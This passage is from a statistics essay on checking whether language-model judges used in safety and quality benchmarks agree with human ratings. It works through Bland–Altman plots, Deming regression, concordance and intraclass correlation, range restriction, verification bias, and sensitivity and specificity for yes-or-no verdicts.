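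Jin and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction for harm scores, using the expert ratings to fit a curve that can bend but never falls as the judge's score rises. The 12 target models' average harm scores ranged from 69.3 to 78.0 before the correction and from 51.5 to 56.1 after it. The models' order stayed mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but the gap between the highest and lowest model shrank by nearly half. Jin and colleagues conclude that their judge can rank models but not measure absolute risk.

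### False slopes from averaged human ratings

Most validations compare one judge with the average of several people, and this can create a slope when the judge has no proportional bias at all. Suppose the true severity of the transcripts has a variance of 4, and the errors of the judge and of any single rater are independent, each with a variance of 2. The judge's scores and one rater's scores then both have a variance of 6, and the plot is level. If five people rate each transcript, the variance of their average error falls to 0.4. The human reference now has a variance of 4.4, but the judge's scores still have a variance of 6:

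covariance of difference and mean = (6 − 4.4)/2 = 0.8

variance of the mean = (6 + 4.4 + 2 × 4)/4 = 4.6

slope = 0.8/4.6 ≈ 0.17

The judge's apparent bias rises by about one point over six points of the scale. The judge's only fault is that its ratings are noisier than the average of five people's ratings, but a researcher would conclude from this rise that it underrates mild outputs and overrates severe ones. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, advise checking the two variances before using the plot.

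*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which tests models for social bias, may contain a real case. Its judge scored lower than the average human rating at the bottom of the scale and slightly higher at the top. (The paper reports the difference as human minus judge.) The paper interprets this as a compressed range in the human ratings. Averaging the human ratings would by itself compress their range, and so would plotting them against the judge's scores, so the pattern is weak evidence of whether the judge exaggerates.

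One remedy is to plot the differences against the human average. When Bland and Altman warned against using one method as the horizontal axis, they were thinking of two methods with similar errors. MedCalc cites a 2008 paper by Krouwer that allows it when one method is a reference standard. The average of many raters comes close to being such a standard. In the example, the false slope is −0.09 against the human average and +0.17 against the mean of judge and humans. As more people rate each transcript, the first slope approaches zero and the second gets slightly steeper. Another remedy is to compare the judge with one rater at a time, which also shows how well it would replace a single person.

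### Deming and Passing–Bablok regression

Clinical laboratories often look for both kinds of bias by fitting a line to one method's readings against the other's. An intercept other than 0 suggests constant bias and a slope other than 1 suggests proportional bias. Ordinary regression ignores error on the horizontal axis, which is why the line came out too flat in Bland and Altman's simulation. Deming regression, as the software maker NCSS explains, allows for error in both methods. The user supplies λ, the variance of the judge's errors divided by the variance of the errors in the human reference. With s_x² and s_y² for the variances of the human and judge scores and s_xy for their covariance, the slope is:

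slope = [ s_y² − λs_x² + √( (s_y² − λs_x²)² + 4λs_xy² ) ] / 2s_xy

In the example with five raters, λ is 2/0.4, or 5, and the formula returns the correct slope of exactly 1. Ordinary regression gives 0.91. A common default, λ = 1, assumes that the judge's scores and the human ratings are equally noisy. With averaged ratings, this default gives a slope of 1.22, which is another false proportional bias.

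Laboratories estimate λ by measuring the same samples twice. This can be badly misleading for a judge, because most of its error on a given output recurs on every run, so repeated runs make the error look close to zero. When Tiwari ran Llama three times on each answer, it gave 97% of answers the same score all three times, yet the differences between its scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With λ near zero, the slope in the example comes out at 1.5. It is safer to try a range of plausible values for λ and see whether the conclusion changes.

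Passing–Bablok regression uses ranks instead. It calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median, adjusted so that swapping the axes doesn't change the result. The intercept is the median of what remains after subtracting the slope times each horizontal value from its vertical value. A few extreme errors hardly affect the line, and the errors needn't follow a normal distribution. However, the method still assumes that the human and judge scores are about equally noisy in proportion to their scales, so averaged ratings distort its results too. It was also designed for continuous measurements. On a 1–5 scale, many pairs of transcripts share a human score, a judge score or both, so their slopes are infinite, zero or undefined.

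### Concordance and intraclass correlation

Researchers who want a single figure can use a coefficient that counts bias as disagreement. The best known is the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, describes it as a measure of departure from the line of equality:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / [ s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)² ]

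For judge A, the variances and the covariance are all 4.41 and the averages differ by 2, so ρ_c = 8.82/12.82, or 0.69. Judge B has a variance of 4.81, a covariance of 4.11 and no difference in averages, so ρ_c = 8.22/9.22, or 0.89. Both calculations divide the sums of squares by *n*. Vallejos divides by *n* − 1, which raises judge A's ρ_c to 0.71 and leaves judge B's unchanged.

The concordance coefficient equals *r* multiplied by a bias correction factor, which is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread. Judge A's coefficient is 1.00 × 0.69 = 0.69, and judge B's is 0.89 × 1.00 = 0.89. Papers should report both *r* and the correction factor, because a concordance of 0.7 could come from a constant bias, which can be subtracted out, or from scatter, which can't.

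The intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores into variation between items, variation between raters and a remainder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the absolute-agreement form for a single rater:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / [ MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E) ]

Here MS_I, MS_R and MS_E are the mean squares for items, raters and the remainder in an analysis of variance, *k* is the number of raters and *n* the number of items. Treating the human reference and the judge as two raters gives 0.71 for judge A and 0.90 for judge B. The consistency form, also common, leaves out the rater term and would give judge A a perfect 1.00, so a paper needs to specify which form of the ICC it reports. In FUSE, the absolute-agreement coefficient between judge and experts was 0.51 for both defence and harm, compared with 0.91 for defence and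 0.85 for harm among the experts.

Both coefficients still depend on the range of the sample, because they compare the errors with the variation between items. If we keep only the middle six of the ten transcripts, with human scores from 5 to 8, judge A still scores each one 2 points too low, and judge B is still off by 1 point on each. But judge A's concordance falls from 0.69 to 0.36, and judge B's falls from 0.89 to 0.66.

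Li and colleagues' results show the same effect. They compared the average score from six language-model judges with the average from 12 people on items from six benchmarks. The judges' average error was 8.5% of the 0–5 scale for MT-Bench, which tests general chat answers, and 13.0% for ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language. The intraclass correlation was 0.52 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for ToxiGen. MT-Bench had smaller errors but a much lower correlation, presumably because its answers differ less in quality.

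The study's main question was whether the grading scale matters. The same people and models scored the same 150 items on three scales and could give fractional scores on each.

| Scale | Intraclass correlation, humans with judges | Average error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale, but the support for this as a general rule is weak, because the errors differ by only about one percentage point and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. There is stronger evidence that a judge's scores don't always convert cleanly from one scale to another. After rescaling, a single model's scores for the same ToxiGen items on the three scales agreed almost perfectly, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95, but on MT-Bench the average was 0.74, and the weakest model's was 0.48. *Contrastive Decoding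 Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) likewise found that judges of summaries are highly sensitive to the range of scores in their instructions. A bias correction measured on one scale may therefore fail on another.

### Short scales and skewed differences

Peak flow meters give readings across hundreds of litres per minute, but judges usually give whole numbers on a short scale with fixed ends. If people give an output the lowest score, the judge can only match it or go higher. In many safety benchmarks most outputs are harmless, so most differences between the judge's scores and the human scores are zero, and the rest are mainly cases where the judge scored higher.

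Limits of agreement describe such data badly. Suppose people give 100 harmless transcripts a score of 1, and the judge gives 90 of them a 1 and the other ten a 6. The bias is +0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, which gives limits of −2.5 to +3.5. But no difference is negative, and all ten of the judge's errors are 5 points, well above the upper limit.

Percentile limits are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences, and they do not assume a normal distribution. In this example they are 0 and +5. MedCalc offers limits based on ranks or quantiles and credits the approach to a 1999 paper by Bland and Altman. Percentile limits need a larger sample, since 2.5% of 40 transcripts is a single transcript. For a scale with only a few values, reporting how often each difference occurred, separately for each human score, is simpler and more informative.

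Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, show what such a table can reveal. They had language models score 597 drawings of clocks, a test for dementia, from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about as good as the best model trained specifically for the task. Its scores for the worst and best drawings were:

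| Human score | Same score | One point towards the middle | Two or more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (97 drawings) | 34 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 (100 drawings) | 22 | 60 | 18 |

Any imperfect judge's scores will look compressed at the ends of a scale, because errors there can go only one way. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that this does not fully explain GPT-5's compression. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 of those that people had scored 5. The specially trained model, tested against the same human scores, did not show this pattern. Giving GPT-5 five example drawings for each score raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. A safety judge that behaved the same way would underrate the danger of the worst outputs, even though almost all its scores were within a point of the human ones.

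A quick check for compression is to compare the standard deviation of the judge's scores with that of the human scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) does this and also reports the average signed error. Its human standard deviation comes from consensus scores. If the consensus is an average, it varies less than individual raters' scores do, so a compressed judge could pass the check.

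A ceiling effect, where nearly all scores are at the top of the scale, makes every statistic hard to interpret. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 experts all gave near-maximum scores. The average Spearman correlation between two experts was only 0.16 because their scores varied so little. Small differences between the judge's scores and the experts' would be just as uninformative in such a sample, because a judge that gave everything full marks would also produce them.

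### Bland–Altman plots of relevance judges

Some researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have applied Bland and Altman's method to language-model judges. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's and human assessors' ratings of how well passages answered search queries, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They report a bias of about 0.28, with GPT-4 the more lenient, but then call the bias negative and give limits of agreement of −2.1 to 1.62. These statements are consistent only if they subtracted GPT-4's score from the human one. A reader who assumed the more natural order, judge minus human, would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 was too strict. In that order, the bias is about +0.28 and the limits are about −1.6 to +2.1.

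On a four-value scale, a judge within those limits can call a passage irrelevant when people found it fairly relevant, or the reverse. The limits are also rough, since 62% of the judgments in the data set are "irrelevant" and the differences are bound to be skewed. The counts of each label give more detail than the single figure of +0.28, which doesn't show that GPT-4 was stricter than people at the top of the scale. It gave fewer 0s and more 1s than people did, but slightly fewer 3s.

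Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, also publish Bland–Altman plots, but each point is a search query, and the values compared are coefficients of agreement, not relevance scores. Their "bias" is the gap between how well the model agrees with people and how well people agree with each other. They found a larger gap and wider limits of agreement for passages in dense clusters of similar topics. This helps to locate disagreement, but the plots can't show whether the judge scores too high or too low.

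## How does the choice of validation cases change the correlation?

An evaluator can raise or lower a judge's correlation with human ratings without changing the judge, by giving people different outputs to rate. The correlation is higher when the judge's errors are small relative to the spread of scores in the validation sample, and that spread depends on which outputs the evaluator picked.

Suppose each judge score *y* is the human score *x* plus an error unrelated to *x*. Call the standard deviation of the human scores *s* and that of the errors *e*. The errors add nothing to the covariance of *x* and *y*, which is therefore s², while the variance of *y* is s² + e². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

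r = s² / [ s × √(s² + e²) ] = s / √(s² + e²)

With *e* fixed at 1 point, the results are:

| Spread of human scores (*s*) | *r* | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | about ±2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | about ±2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | about ±2 |

Scores spread evenly over a 1–10 scale have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the first row roughly matches a sample that covers the whole scale. In the last row, nearly all the human scores are within one point of their average. The judge's errors are the same size in every row.

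Bland and Altman found the same pattern in the simulated measurements from their 2003 article. The correlation was 0.86 overall, but 0.60 among subjects with true values of 10 or less and 0.62 among the rest. (Bland and Altman had already made the point in 1986 with their peak-flow readings.)

Researchers can easily mistake this effect for a discovery. One team found a correlation of 0.85 between abdominal circumference and body mass index in 150 diabetic patients, but little or no correlation among those in the middle range of body mass index. They concluded that doctors should take particular care to measure the abdomen in that group. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, divided measurements from a different population, with an overall correlation of 0.82, into four ranges of body mass index. The correlation was lower within each range than overall, although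 the line relating the two measurements should be the same in each, apart from chance.

### Easy cases and narrow ranges

Human ratings have about the widest spread possible when the sample consists of flagrant harms and plain refusals. Suppose people score half the outputs, all refusals, at 1 or 2 and the other half, all flagrant harms, at 9 or 10. A crude program that gives every refusal a 1 and everything else a 10 would have a correlation of 0.99 with the human ratings, even though it can't tell a mildly harmful answer from a catastrophic one.

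*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) tests three language-model judges on entity alignment, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. The two authors scored 102 pairs of entries from 0 to 10, and their scores formed two clusters, averaging 9.8 for matching pairs and 1.9 for non-matching ones. Across all pairs, the judges' scores had Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the authors' scores. Within the matching pairs, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.41 when the judges could see the decision they were assessing.

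Ravideshik and Kejriwal suspected that judges were rationalising whatever decision they were shown, but they acknowledge that the low correlations don't establish this. There were only 50 matching pairs, and people gave all of them high scores, which left little variation for the judges' scores to correlate with. I think they are right to be cautious. The overall correlations call for equal caution because they depend heavily on the gap of nearly eight points between the two groups.

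The same problem occurs in speech quality testing. In *Beyond Correlation*, Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) tested two programs that predict how people will rate a recording's quality. Over three full databases, the programs' Pearson correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. The correlations dropped markedly when they kept only the best or worst half of the recordings, or only the best or worst quarter.

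They also simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into thirds. For normally distributed data, the theoretical correlation is about 0.58 in the top and bottom thirds but only 0.31 in the middle third, where the values lie closest together. The threshold in a safety benchmark is often in the middle.

Ragano and colleagues propose replacing correlation with a measure of how often the program correctly ranks pairs of recordings, counting only pairs whose human ratings have non-overlapping confidence intervals. This measure changed much less than correlation did on restricted ranges, partly because it leaves out pairs with close ratings. Because it omits those pairs and does not detect systematic bias, it would be a poor test of a judge near a threshold.

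A low correlation can therefore occur even when the judge is accurate, but evaluators should check whether that is the case. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people and a judge rated the quality of analogies that three models had written under different conditions. The Spearman correlation was 0.81 for the Qwen model's outputs and 0.50 for the Llama model's. The paper attributes the Llama figure to outputs that differed little in quality. That is plausible, but the judge was itself a Qwen model and each correlation is based on 30 items, so the judge's familiarity with Qwen outputs or chance could also explain the gap. Comparing the spread of the judge's errors for each model would help separate these explanations.

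### Outliers in text-generation research

Machine translation researchers encountered the problem of extreme cases before language-model judges became common. They validated automatic metrics by correlating each system's average metric score with its average human score. Each case was a whole translation system, and there were often only 10 to 15 of them, so one very bad system could dominate the correlation.

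Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed results from an annual machine translation competition. For English to German, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems. When they removed two outliers, which produced terrible translations, the correlation fell to −0.01. The metric separated those two systems from the rest, but its scores had no detectable relationship with human ratings of the other 20. For English to Kazakh, removing two systems lowered the correlation for BLEU, the best-known metric, from 0.85 to 0.58.

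An outlier can also lower the correlation. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati-to-English system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Deleting that system would hide a real error by the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They identify outliers only by how far a system's human score is from the median, because a system that is unusual only in how its human and metric scores combine may be evidence of a metric's mistake.

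Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, warn that outliers can inflate Pearson's *r* arbitrarily, and prefer to measure how often a metric picks the better of two systems. That rate still depends on which pairs the researcher includes. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, cite a finding that ROUGE-1, a metric for summaries, had near-zero correlation with human judgement among systems about 0.5 points apart, the size of improvement that papers typically reported. It ranked systems correctly when they were 5 to 10 points apart.

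A few flagrant outputs can have the same effect. The judge in the last row of the first table has *e* = 1, *s* = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.45. If 5% of the outputs, or two in a validation sample of 40, score 8 points higher than the rest, the variance of the human ratings rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 64, or 3.29, and the correlation rises to 0.88.

### Correcting for range restriction

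Psychologists have long had a formula for this problem, because an employer who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have performed. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out the standard corrections by Thorndike. If selection depended directly on one of the two correlated variables, then:

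ρ = (S/s) × r / √[ 1 + r²(S²/s² − 1) ]

Here *r* is the correlation in the sample, *s* is the standard deviation of the selection variable in the sample, and *S* is its standard deviation in the full population. Putting r = 0.71, s = 1 and S = 3 into the formula gives 0.95, as in the first table.

Selection may instead depend on a third variable *z*, such as the score from a cheap keyword filter. The correction then needs the sample correlations of *z* with both sets of scores. With k = S_z²/s_z² − 1:

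ρ = (r_xy + r_zx × r_zy × k) / √[ (1 + r_zx² × k)(1 + r_zy² × k) ]

Employers normally use these formulas to raise a correlation, but safety evaluators will often need to lower one because their validation samples tend to contain more extreme cases than the benchmark does. For example, Bloom's Spearman correlation of 0.86 came from transcripts picked from across the range of scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 2.9, and scores in an ordinary run had one of 1.5, the first formula would give about 0.66. This is only a rough estimate, because I assumed both standard deviations and the formula is meant for Pearson correlations.

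Both corrections assume that the relationship is a straight line and that the errors around it have the same spread everywhere. Pfaffel and colleagues cite evidence that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. I would be more careful with judges, because FUSE's judge overrated cases in some parts of the scale far more than in others, and a short scale reduces the spread of errors at its ends.

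*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that a legitimate correction also needs accurate estimates of the standard deviation in both the sample and the population, and that few of the primary studies in its field reported range restriction at all. (It also says that halving the standard deviation calls for doubling the correlation. That is nearly true for small correlations, but doubling 0.7 would give 1.4, where the formula gives 0.89.) An evaluator who selects outputs by judge score can calculate *S*, because the judge can score the whole benchmark.

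If people label cases only as "safe" or "unsafe", Pfaffel and colleagues recommend treating the unlabelled cases as missing data. A logistic regression fitted to the labelled cases estimates the probability that each unlabelled case is unsafe. The researcher draws labels from those probabilities many times, calculates the correlation for each completed data set, and averages the results. In simulations, this method was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas, and it also estimated the share of positive cases in the whole population. The method assumes that the chance of a missing label depends only on scores the researcher has. If people labelled only high-scoring outputs, the regression must also extrapolate to lower scores, where there are no labels.

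No correction of this kind measures agreement. It estimates what the correlation would be in another population, and that figure still ignores systematic bias.

### Five samples, one judge

Evaluators choose validation samples in several ways, and correlation and raw agreement (the share of outputs that the judge and people put on the same side of the threshold) don't always move together. Consider an invented benchmark of 1,000 outputs: 800 refusals with an average human score of 1.5, 160 borderline answers averaging 5.5, and 40 flagrant harms averaging 9.5. The human scores have a standard deviation of 1 among the borderline answers and 0.5 in the other groups. The judge has no bias, its errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 5.5. Assuming normal distributions and ignoring the ends of the scale, the expected results are:

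| Validation sample | *r* | Raw agreement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | 0.91 | 96% | 0 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.96 | 92% | 0 |
| Half refusals, half flagrant harms | 0.97 | 100% | 0 |
| Borderline answers only | 0.71 | 75% | 0 |
| Outputs the judge flagged | 0.86 | 83% | +0.4 |

Sampling equally from each group raises the correlation and lowers the agreement, because the sample contains more flagrant harms and more borderline answers than the benchmark does. A sample of hard cases lowers both.

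The first four samples all have limits of agreement of about ±2. The last one doesn't, because its outputs were chosen using the judge's own scores. The sample includes borderline outputs that the judge happened to score too high and omits those it scored too low, so an unbiased judge appears too severe. Stable limits therefore depend on choosing outputs without regard to the judge's errors.

Even a random sample represents only the outputs it was drawn from. For *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a human expert checked 50 random responses, but all came from one model in one condition, and that model was also the judge. According to the paper, this check doesn't guarantee validity elsewhere. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found Spearman correlations of 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness on a sample of 198 answers from one model, stratified by topic and user attribute.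 Other models' answers could vary more or less in quality, which would change the correlation even if the judge's errors stayed the same size.

### When people check only flagged outputs

A sample of flagged outputs can't include harms that the judge missed, which is a worse defect than its correlation. In the invented benchmark, the judge flags 100 of the 120 unsafe outputs, so its sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs it flags, is 83%. It also flags 20 safe outputs. An evaluator who reads only the flagged outputs sees these 20 false alarms but none of the 20 misses, and would calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

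Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Doctors typically recommend a prostate biopsy only if a blood test for prostate-specific antigen is above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many cancers the test misses, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out unverified patients usually makes sensitivity too high and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears, too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

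Sometimes researchers verify the negative results with a weaker check instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans, only 57 had the standard X-ray examination of the arteries, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. A safety team would do something similar if experts read the flagged outputs and a second language model checked the rest.

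The remedy is to have people label some of the outputs that the judge passed. Suppose they read all 120 flagged outputs and a random 88 of the 880 others. On average, those 88 will contain two missed harms. Pooling the labels would give a sensitivity of 100/102, or 98%. But each of the 88 stands for ten outputs, so the two misses stand for 20, and the estimate becomes 100/120, or 83%. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for medical tests based on this idea. Their correction requires that the decision to verify a case depend only on the test result and other recorded information.

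This estimate can be very unstable. About one time in eight, the 88 outputs would contain no missed harms, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. With four missed harms, it would be 71%. The simulation study on verification bias found the available corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, as happens when a good judge is tested on a benchmark with few harmful outputs. An evaluator can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as the sample also covers the low scores.

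### Reweighting a deliberately difficult sample

Oversampling hard cases is often sensible, because people's time is expensive and most easy cases teach the evaluator little. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this while testing combinations of seven defences against jailbreaks. Their judge labelled each response five times and took the majority verdict. One of the authors then labelled 618 responses without seeing the judge's verdict:

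| Responses | Number | Agreement with the automated label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's five votes split | 341 | 56% |
| Judge declined, a second model decided | 197 | 77% |
| Judge's five votes unanimous | 80 | 79% |

Pooling the three groups gives 66% agreement, but this mainly reflects how many responses Alotaibi and Ahmed took from each group. They state that their results describe the sample, not the full set of responses. For example, if a benchmark had 90% unanimous votes and 10% split votes, the expected agreement would be about 77%. That estimate would also need adjusting, because they chose the 80 unanimous cases so that the judge had labeled half of them successful attacks.

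Even when all five votes agreed, the annotator disagreed with about one in five of the verdicts. (With 80 cases the 95% interval runs from 69% to 86%, and a single annotator can be wrong too. On relabelling 124 responses, the annotator repeated the earlier label 93% of the time.)

To reweight a stratified sample, multiply the agreement in each group by that group's share of the whole benchmark and add up the results. With 100 outputs from each group of the invented benchmark:

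0.80 × 100% + 0.16 × 75% + 0.04 × 100% = 96%

This estimate matches the one from the random sample and is more precise. Its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 300 outputs chosen at random, because more of the labels are in the group where the judge makes mistakes. The same weights can be used to estimate the bias, the spread of errors and the correlation. However, they also magnify rare errors in large groups. If the judge got one of the 100 refusals wrong, the estimate would fall by 0.8 points.

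The evaluator can reweight the results only if they record how each output was selected and how large each group is in the benchmark. The best starting point is a random sample from the models, prompts and attacks the judge will be used on, with extra cases near the threshold. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes such a sample, in which people rated 300 of 2,500 outputs, stratified by model family, target behaviour and whether the judges' scores were low, middling or high.

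A paper should also report how many outputs received each human score and the spread of the judge's errors. Readers can then estimate the correlation they would get on their own data. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.90 on a sample whose human scores have a standard deviation of 2.9. If its errors are unrelated to the human scores, they have a standard deviation of about 1.4. On outputs whose human scores have a standard deviation of only 1, the same judge should then have a correlation of about 0.58.

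## What should replace correlation when the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict?

Limits of agreement describe distances between scores, so they don't apply when a judge returns only "safe" or "unsafe". The evaluator can only count right and wrong verdicts, and needs to count two kinds of wrong verdict separately because their consequences are very different. A miss lets a harmful output pass as safe, while a false alarm counts a harmless output as a violation. A correlation coefficient doesn't give the rate of either error.

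### The two-by-two table

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for models that answer spoken questions. The judge was a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human safety labels. To check it, annotators labelled 500 responses from five target models without seeing the judge's label, the target model's name or whether the defence was on.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
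|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: unsafe** | 183 | 3 (misses) | 186 |
| **Humans: safe** | 43 (false alarms) | 271 | 314 |
| **Total** | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Dividing along the rows gives sensitivity and specificity, and dividing down the columns gives the two predictive values:

sensitivity (share of unsafe responses that the judge flags) = 183/186 = 98.4%

specificity (share of safe responses that the judge passes) = 271/314 = 86.3%

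positive predictive value (share of flagged responses that are unsafe) = 183/226 = 81.0%

negative predictive value (share of passed responses that are safe) = 271/274 = 98.9%

Someone deciding whether to believe a verdict needs the predictive values. These change with prevalence, the true share of unsafe outputs. In this sample, 37% of the responses were unsafe. On a benchmark where 5% are unsafe, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 27%, so nearly three in four of its flags would be false alarms.

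Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence, which makes them better figures to carry from one data set to another, but they do depend on how difficult the cases are. In the invented benchmark of the previous section, the judge caught all 40 flagrant harms but only 60 of the 80 borderline ones, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 75% to 100% depending on the mix of flagrant and borderline harms.

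Only the harmful cases also count toward sensitivity, however large the whole sample is. A random sample of 200 outputs at 5% prevalence contains about ten harmful ones, and a judge that catches all ten could have a true sensitivity of about 70%. If several outputs come from the same prompt, or the judge rates one output on several criteria, its errors tend to cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise resampling whole items rather than single verdicts when calculating confidence intervals.

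### Misleading denominators

Papers often publish error rates without the table, and they may not have divided by the total that a rate's name implies. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Two experts checked 270 of the judge's verdicts. The paper reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which it takes to mean that the judge misses one violation in ten.

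The judge missed 26 violations, which is 9.6% of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper does not give the number of harmful responses, but its other figures narrow it to between 193 and 196. The judge raised 10 false alarms, and 94.4% of its flags were correct, so it must have correctly flagged 167 to 170 harmful responses, in addition to the 26 it missed. It therefore missed between 13.3% and 13.5% of the harmful responses.

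The false alarm rate has the same fault. Said and Sani report 3.7% and conclude that the judge is rarely too strict, but that figure is 10 false alarms out of all 270 responses. Only 74 to 77 of the responses were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

Lin and colleagues also divide their misses by the whole sample, which gives a false negative rate of 3/500, or 0.6%. The correct denominator is the 186 actual positives, and here the rate is still low, at 3/186 or 1.6%.

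| | Raw agreement | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said and Sani's judge | 86.7% | about 13% | about 13% |
| Lin and colleagues' judge | 90.8% | 1.6% | 13.7% |

The two judges raise false alarms about equally often but differ greatly in how much harm they miss. If the denominator were the whole sample, the false alarm rates would be 3.7% and 8.6%. The second judge would then seem to raise false alarms more than twice as often as the first, only because its sample contained more safe responses.

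This mistake is most serious when harm is rare. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a judge that missed all of them would have a "false negative rate" of only 5%.

Knowing the type of error also helps find its cause. Lin and colleagues reread their 43 false alarms and found that in each one the target model had refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a lawful alternative. The judge had apparently reacted to the topic.

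### Five coefficients, one number

A researcher can code "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0 and calculate a correlation anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on such data Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. Call the correct flags *a*, the misses *b*, the false alarms *c* and the correct passes *d*. Pearson's formula then simplifies to phi:

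φ = (ad − bc) / √[ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ]

For Lin and colleagues' judge:

φ = (183 × 271 − 3 × 43) / √(186 × 314 × 226 × 274) = 0.82

This formula is also called the Matthews coefficient. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. With only two values, all the safe outputs share one rank and all the unsafe outputs share another, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves *r* unchanged.

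Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the judge and the humans both label the same output unsafe and the other safe, and discordant if their labels are reversed. There are *ad* concordant pairs and *bc* discordant pairs. Tau-b subtracts *bc* from *ad* and divides the difference by the square root of the product of two counts: the number of pairs with different human labels, (a + b)(c + d), and the number with different judge labels, (a + c)(b + d). The result is again phi, so a paper that reports three of these coefficients provides no more evidence than if it reported one.

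Cohen's kappa is slightly different. It compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement expected if the judge and the humans assigned their labels independently, each at their usual rate:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, p_e is 0.372 × 0.452 + 0.628 × 0.548, or 0.512, and kappa is (0.908 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512), or 0.81. Rearranging the formula shows how kappa relates to phi:

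κ = (ad − bc) / ½[ (a + b)(b + d) + (c + d)(a + c) ]

Kappa has the same numerator as phi. Its denominator is the ordinary average of two products, 186 × 274 and 314 × 226, while phi's is their geometric mean (the square root of one times the other). The ordinary average is larger unless the two products are equal, which happens when the judge and the humans flag the same number of outputs. If their flag rates differ, kappa is therefore closer to zero than phi.

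Reporting the judge's flag rate alongside the human one is a simpler and much clearer way to show that the two have drifted apart than the gap between phi and kappa, which Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using. Lin and colleagues' judge flagged 226 responses, over a fifth more than the 186 that people flagged, yet the gap between phi and kappa is only 0.01.

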